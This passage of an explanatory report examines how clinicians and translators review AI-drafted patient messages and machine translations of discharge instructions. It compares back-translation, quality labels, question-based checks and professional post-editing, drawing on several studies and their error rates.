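These findings don't contradict the planted-error study, because a doctor can edit a draft without finding its errors. Shortening a reply or making it sound friendlier counts as an edit. Researchers often measure editing by the number of characters changed or the change in length, and neither measure shows whether a wrong dose is still there. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians catch errors would have to plant some, or have someone else check a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

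Nguyen explains that a California law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer on AI-written communications unless a human has reviewed them. If a doctor skims a draft and approves it without noticing an error, the patient may receive the error without the disclaimer.

### Judging a translation without reading the language

A doctor who can't read Spanish can't compare the woman's translation with the English page, so they need some substitute in English. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared two such substitutes.

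In *quality estimation*, software scores a translation by comparing it directly with the source. In *back-translation*, software turns the translation back into English so that the doctor can compare that version with the original.

The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real sets of emergency-department instructions into Chinese. They chose many of the sentences because they were likely to cause trouble. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much clinical risk it posed. They found 13 of the 28 inadequate.

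Another 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, then decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first did this without help. Afterwards, 30 repeated the task with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation. The label had three levels, from "consistent with the source" to preserving only some of the meaning. The table shows how often each group made the right decision about seven of the sentences, shortened here.

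| Instruction | Risk from the translation | Right decision with quality label | Right decision with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take clonazepam for a week | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| Take doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day | High | 53% | 94% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
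| A vasovagal response can make people faint | Moderate | 23% | 80% |
| Norco causes drowsiness, so do not drink or drive | Moderate | 43% | 71% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 23% | 31% |

Back-translation worked much better than the quality labels for the riskier sentences. The labels missed many of these errors because the software rated the translations too highly. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, it gave two the best label and five the middle one, which indicated to doctors that the translation kept most of the meaning. A translation can fit that description and still be dangerous, for example if its only error is dropping the "not" before "ibuprofen."

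But back-translation didn't make the doctors better judges overall. Mehandru and colleagues also scored each decision by the doctor's confidence, from 1 to 5:

score = average of (+ confidence ÷ 5 if right, − confidence ÷ 5 if wrong)

On this measure, multiplied by 100, a doctor who is always right and fully confident scores 100, and one who guesses scores about 0. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels. With back-translation it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6, because those doctors did worse on translations that were adequate.

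Some of the apparent success of back-translation may therefore come from doctors being more suspicious of all translations, and the study can't fully separate this from real detection of errors. A doctor who rejected every translation would catch every error, but no patient would get written instructions in Chinese. Equally suspicious doctors would reject more good translations on a ward, where a smaller share of sentences would be faulty.

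The doctors were more confident in the aid that let more of the dangerous translations through. Asked about using the tools in their work, the quality-label group gave the labels 2.6 out of 5, while the back-translation group gave Google Translate 1.6. But back-translation can also raise confidence. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wrote messages to a hotel in a language they didn't know. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident in the translation without improving it.

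The experiment tested one language and an older version of Google Translate. The doctors were also told to assume an interpreter had already explained the instructions to the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

### Errors that back-translation hides

In the epilepsy example, the Chinese translation referred to a "seizure of seizure" and treated the "bridge" in "clonazepam bridge" as part of the drug's name. The doctor meant a short course of clonazepam to cover the patient for a week. Errors like these often produce strange English when software translates them back, so an attentive doctor will notice them.

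Other errors vanish on the way back. The table shows three possible results for the woman's instructions, with a line added about missed doses.

| English source | Spanish translation | Back-translation | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take ibuprofen | Tome ibuprofeno | Take ibuprofen | The translation is wrong, which is true |
| Take apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Tome apixabán 5 mg dos veces al día | Drink apixaban 5 mg twice a day | The translation looks wrong, but it is correct |
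| If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember | Si extraña una dosis, tómela en cuanto se acuerde | If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember | The translation looks perfect, but it is wrong |

The second row is a false alarm. "Tomar" can mean to take or to drink, and the software chose the wrong meaning only when translating back into English. The third row contains an error that the back-translation doesn't show. The Spanish uses "extrañar", which means to miss a person, but English uses "miss" for both that and the intended meaning, so the back-translation matches the original exactly.

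The same thing could happen with a more dangerous mistake. Suppose a page tells a patient to take one tablet once a day, and the software leaves "once" untranslated. In Spanish, "once" means eleven. Software translating the sentence back into English might well leave "once" unchanged, and the doctor would see nothing wrong.

Using a different program to translate the text back may expose some errors that one program makes in both directions. It wouldn't reliably help with "extrañar", since any competent program could translate that word as "miss".

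### Asking questions of both texts

A back-translation still leaves the doctor to spot the difference between two English texts, which is tiring on a long page. *AskQE* (2025) describes a method that does part of this work with questions, much as QuestEval does for summaries. Software writes questions about the source and compares the answers it gets from the source and from the back-translation. For the woman's page, it might work like this:

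| Question | Answer from the doctor's page | Answer from the back-translation | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often should you take apixaban? | Twice a day | Once a day | No |
| Should you take ibuprofen? | No | No | Yes |
| When is the blood test? | In one week | In one week | Yes |

The method is meant for people who know only the source language. Its developers compare it with three automatic measures. Two, xCOMET-QE and MetricX-QE, examine the source and the translation directly, much as the software in the physicians' study did. The third scores how similar the source is to the back-translation. If the translation changes a frequency, the method's questions reveal a clear mismatch that a doctor can act on, which a similarity score does not.

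That is close to what doctors say they want. In the survey by Mehandru and colleagues, doctors most often asked for a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine.

Like QuestEval, *AskQE* depends on asking the right questions. Because it relies on the back-translation, it also misses the errors that back-translation hides. A question about what to do after a missed dose would get the same answer from both texts. When the answers differ, someone who reads Spanish still has to decide whether the error came from the translation or the back-translation.

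### Correction by professional translators

A professional translator can compare the original with the AI translation and correct any errors. This is called *post-editing*, and it is one way to meet the Section 1557 rule. Brewster and colleagues, who found GPT-4o weak in Armenian and Somali, also tested whether post-editing could fix its translations.

The researchers produced three translations of each of the 20 discharge passages in each of the six languages. The passages averaged 75 words. GPT-4o wrote the first translation, a professional translator corrected it to make the second, and a different professional translated the English from scratch for the third. Raters saw the English and all three translations in random order, without knowing who or what had produced each. The linguists among the raters worked for a different company from the translators.

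| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch | Overall quality of the post-edited version, compared with the professional one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Higher |
| Simplified Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Higher |
| Average | 7.1 | 16.8 | |

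Post-editing took less than half as long as professional translation on average, and the result was at least as good on most measures. In Armenian, GPT-4o alone scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, while the post-edited version scored 3.9 and the professional translation 3.6. In Spanish, the post-edited version scored 4.7 for adequacy, which measures how well a translation preserves information, compared with 4.3 for the professional one. Across all languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

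Somali was the main exception. The post-edited translations scored lower than the professional ones for adequacy and fluency, though still high, and about the same for meaning, severity of errors and overall quality. Raters chose the post-edited version 38.3% of the time and the professional one 42.5%, a difference too small to show a clear preference.

One possible reason is that the Somali translator accepted too much of the draft. GPT-4o's Somali was among its worst work, yet the translator spent only 3.9 minutes on each passage, less than half the time spent on the much better Spanish drafts. The Armenian drafts were also poor, but their translator spent 11.2 minutes on each passage, saved almost no time and produced a better text than the professional working from scratch. The study had few translators, so the Somali result could also reflect that person's speed or skill. Either way,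 a hospital that pushes translators to edit quickly may lose some of the benefit, especially in languages that AI translates badly.

The study is also limited because its ratings are averages, which don't show how many dangerous errors remained. Even a translation as good as a professional's can contain errors, as the professional translations in Seattle did.

The times also exclude the wait before a translator starts work. If the woman's page had 200 words, post-editing at the pace of the Spanish passages would take about 24 minutes, compared with 44 for a new translation. Saving those 20 minutes won't get her the page today if no translator starts on it until Thursday, so a hospital would need translators who can start immediately.

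Brewster and colleagues suggest that AI might translate without review for some low-risk, nonclinical tasks, such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where it has met rigorous standards. For clinical text, they favour introducing post-editing cautiously.

### Choosing a reviewer

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can compare | Time needed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reading a draft in their own language | The draft with the source, if they open it, or with their memory | Inconsistent savings over writing it themselves | Most physicians missed critical planted errors |
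| Clinician who can't read the translation | The English source with a back-translation, or a quality label | No time reported in the physicians' study | For the six riskier sentences above, 3% to 29% of doctors accepted a bad translation with back-translation, and 20% to 77% with a label |
| Professional translator who post-edits | Both languages, line by line | 7.1 minutes for about 75 words | Similar to or fewer than a professional translation, judging by ratings, but less adequate in Somali |

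The error figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that doctors are better at judging Chinese translations than English drafts. In the translation study, doctors knew they were judging quality, saw one sentence at a time and encountered errors in almost half of them. A doctor clearing an inbox has none of those advantages.

A translator is the best reviewer of the Spanish but can only check it against the text they receive. If the hospital sends only an English summary that omits the blood test, the translator will rightly approve a Spanish page that omits it too. The hospital could prevent this by having the doctor compare the English summary with the original page, then sending the translator both. The doctor is also better placed to notice a wrong dose in the original.

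If no translator is free before the woman leaves, back-translation is a reasonable way to catch some of the worst errors. But it doesn't satisfy the US rule, and an ordinary discharge is unlikely to count as an emergency. The nurse could have a qualified interpreter go through the page with the woman by telephone and send her the checked translation later. The woman would then go home without written instructions she can read, and Mehandru and colleagues cite evidence that interpreting alone isn't enough to help patients remember what to do after they leave.
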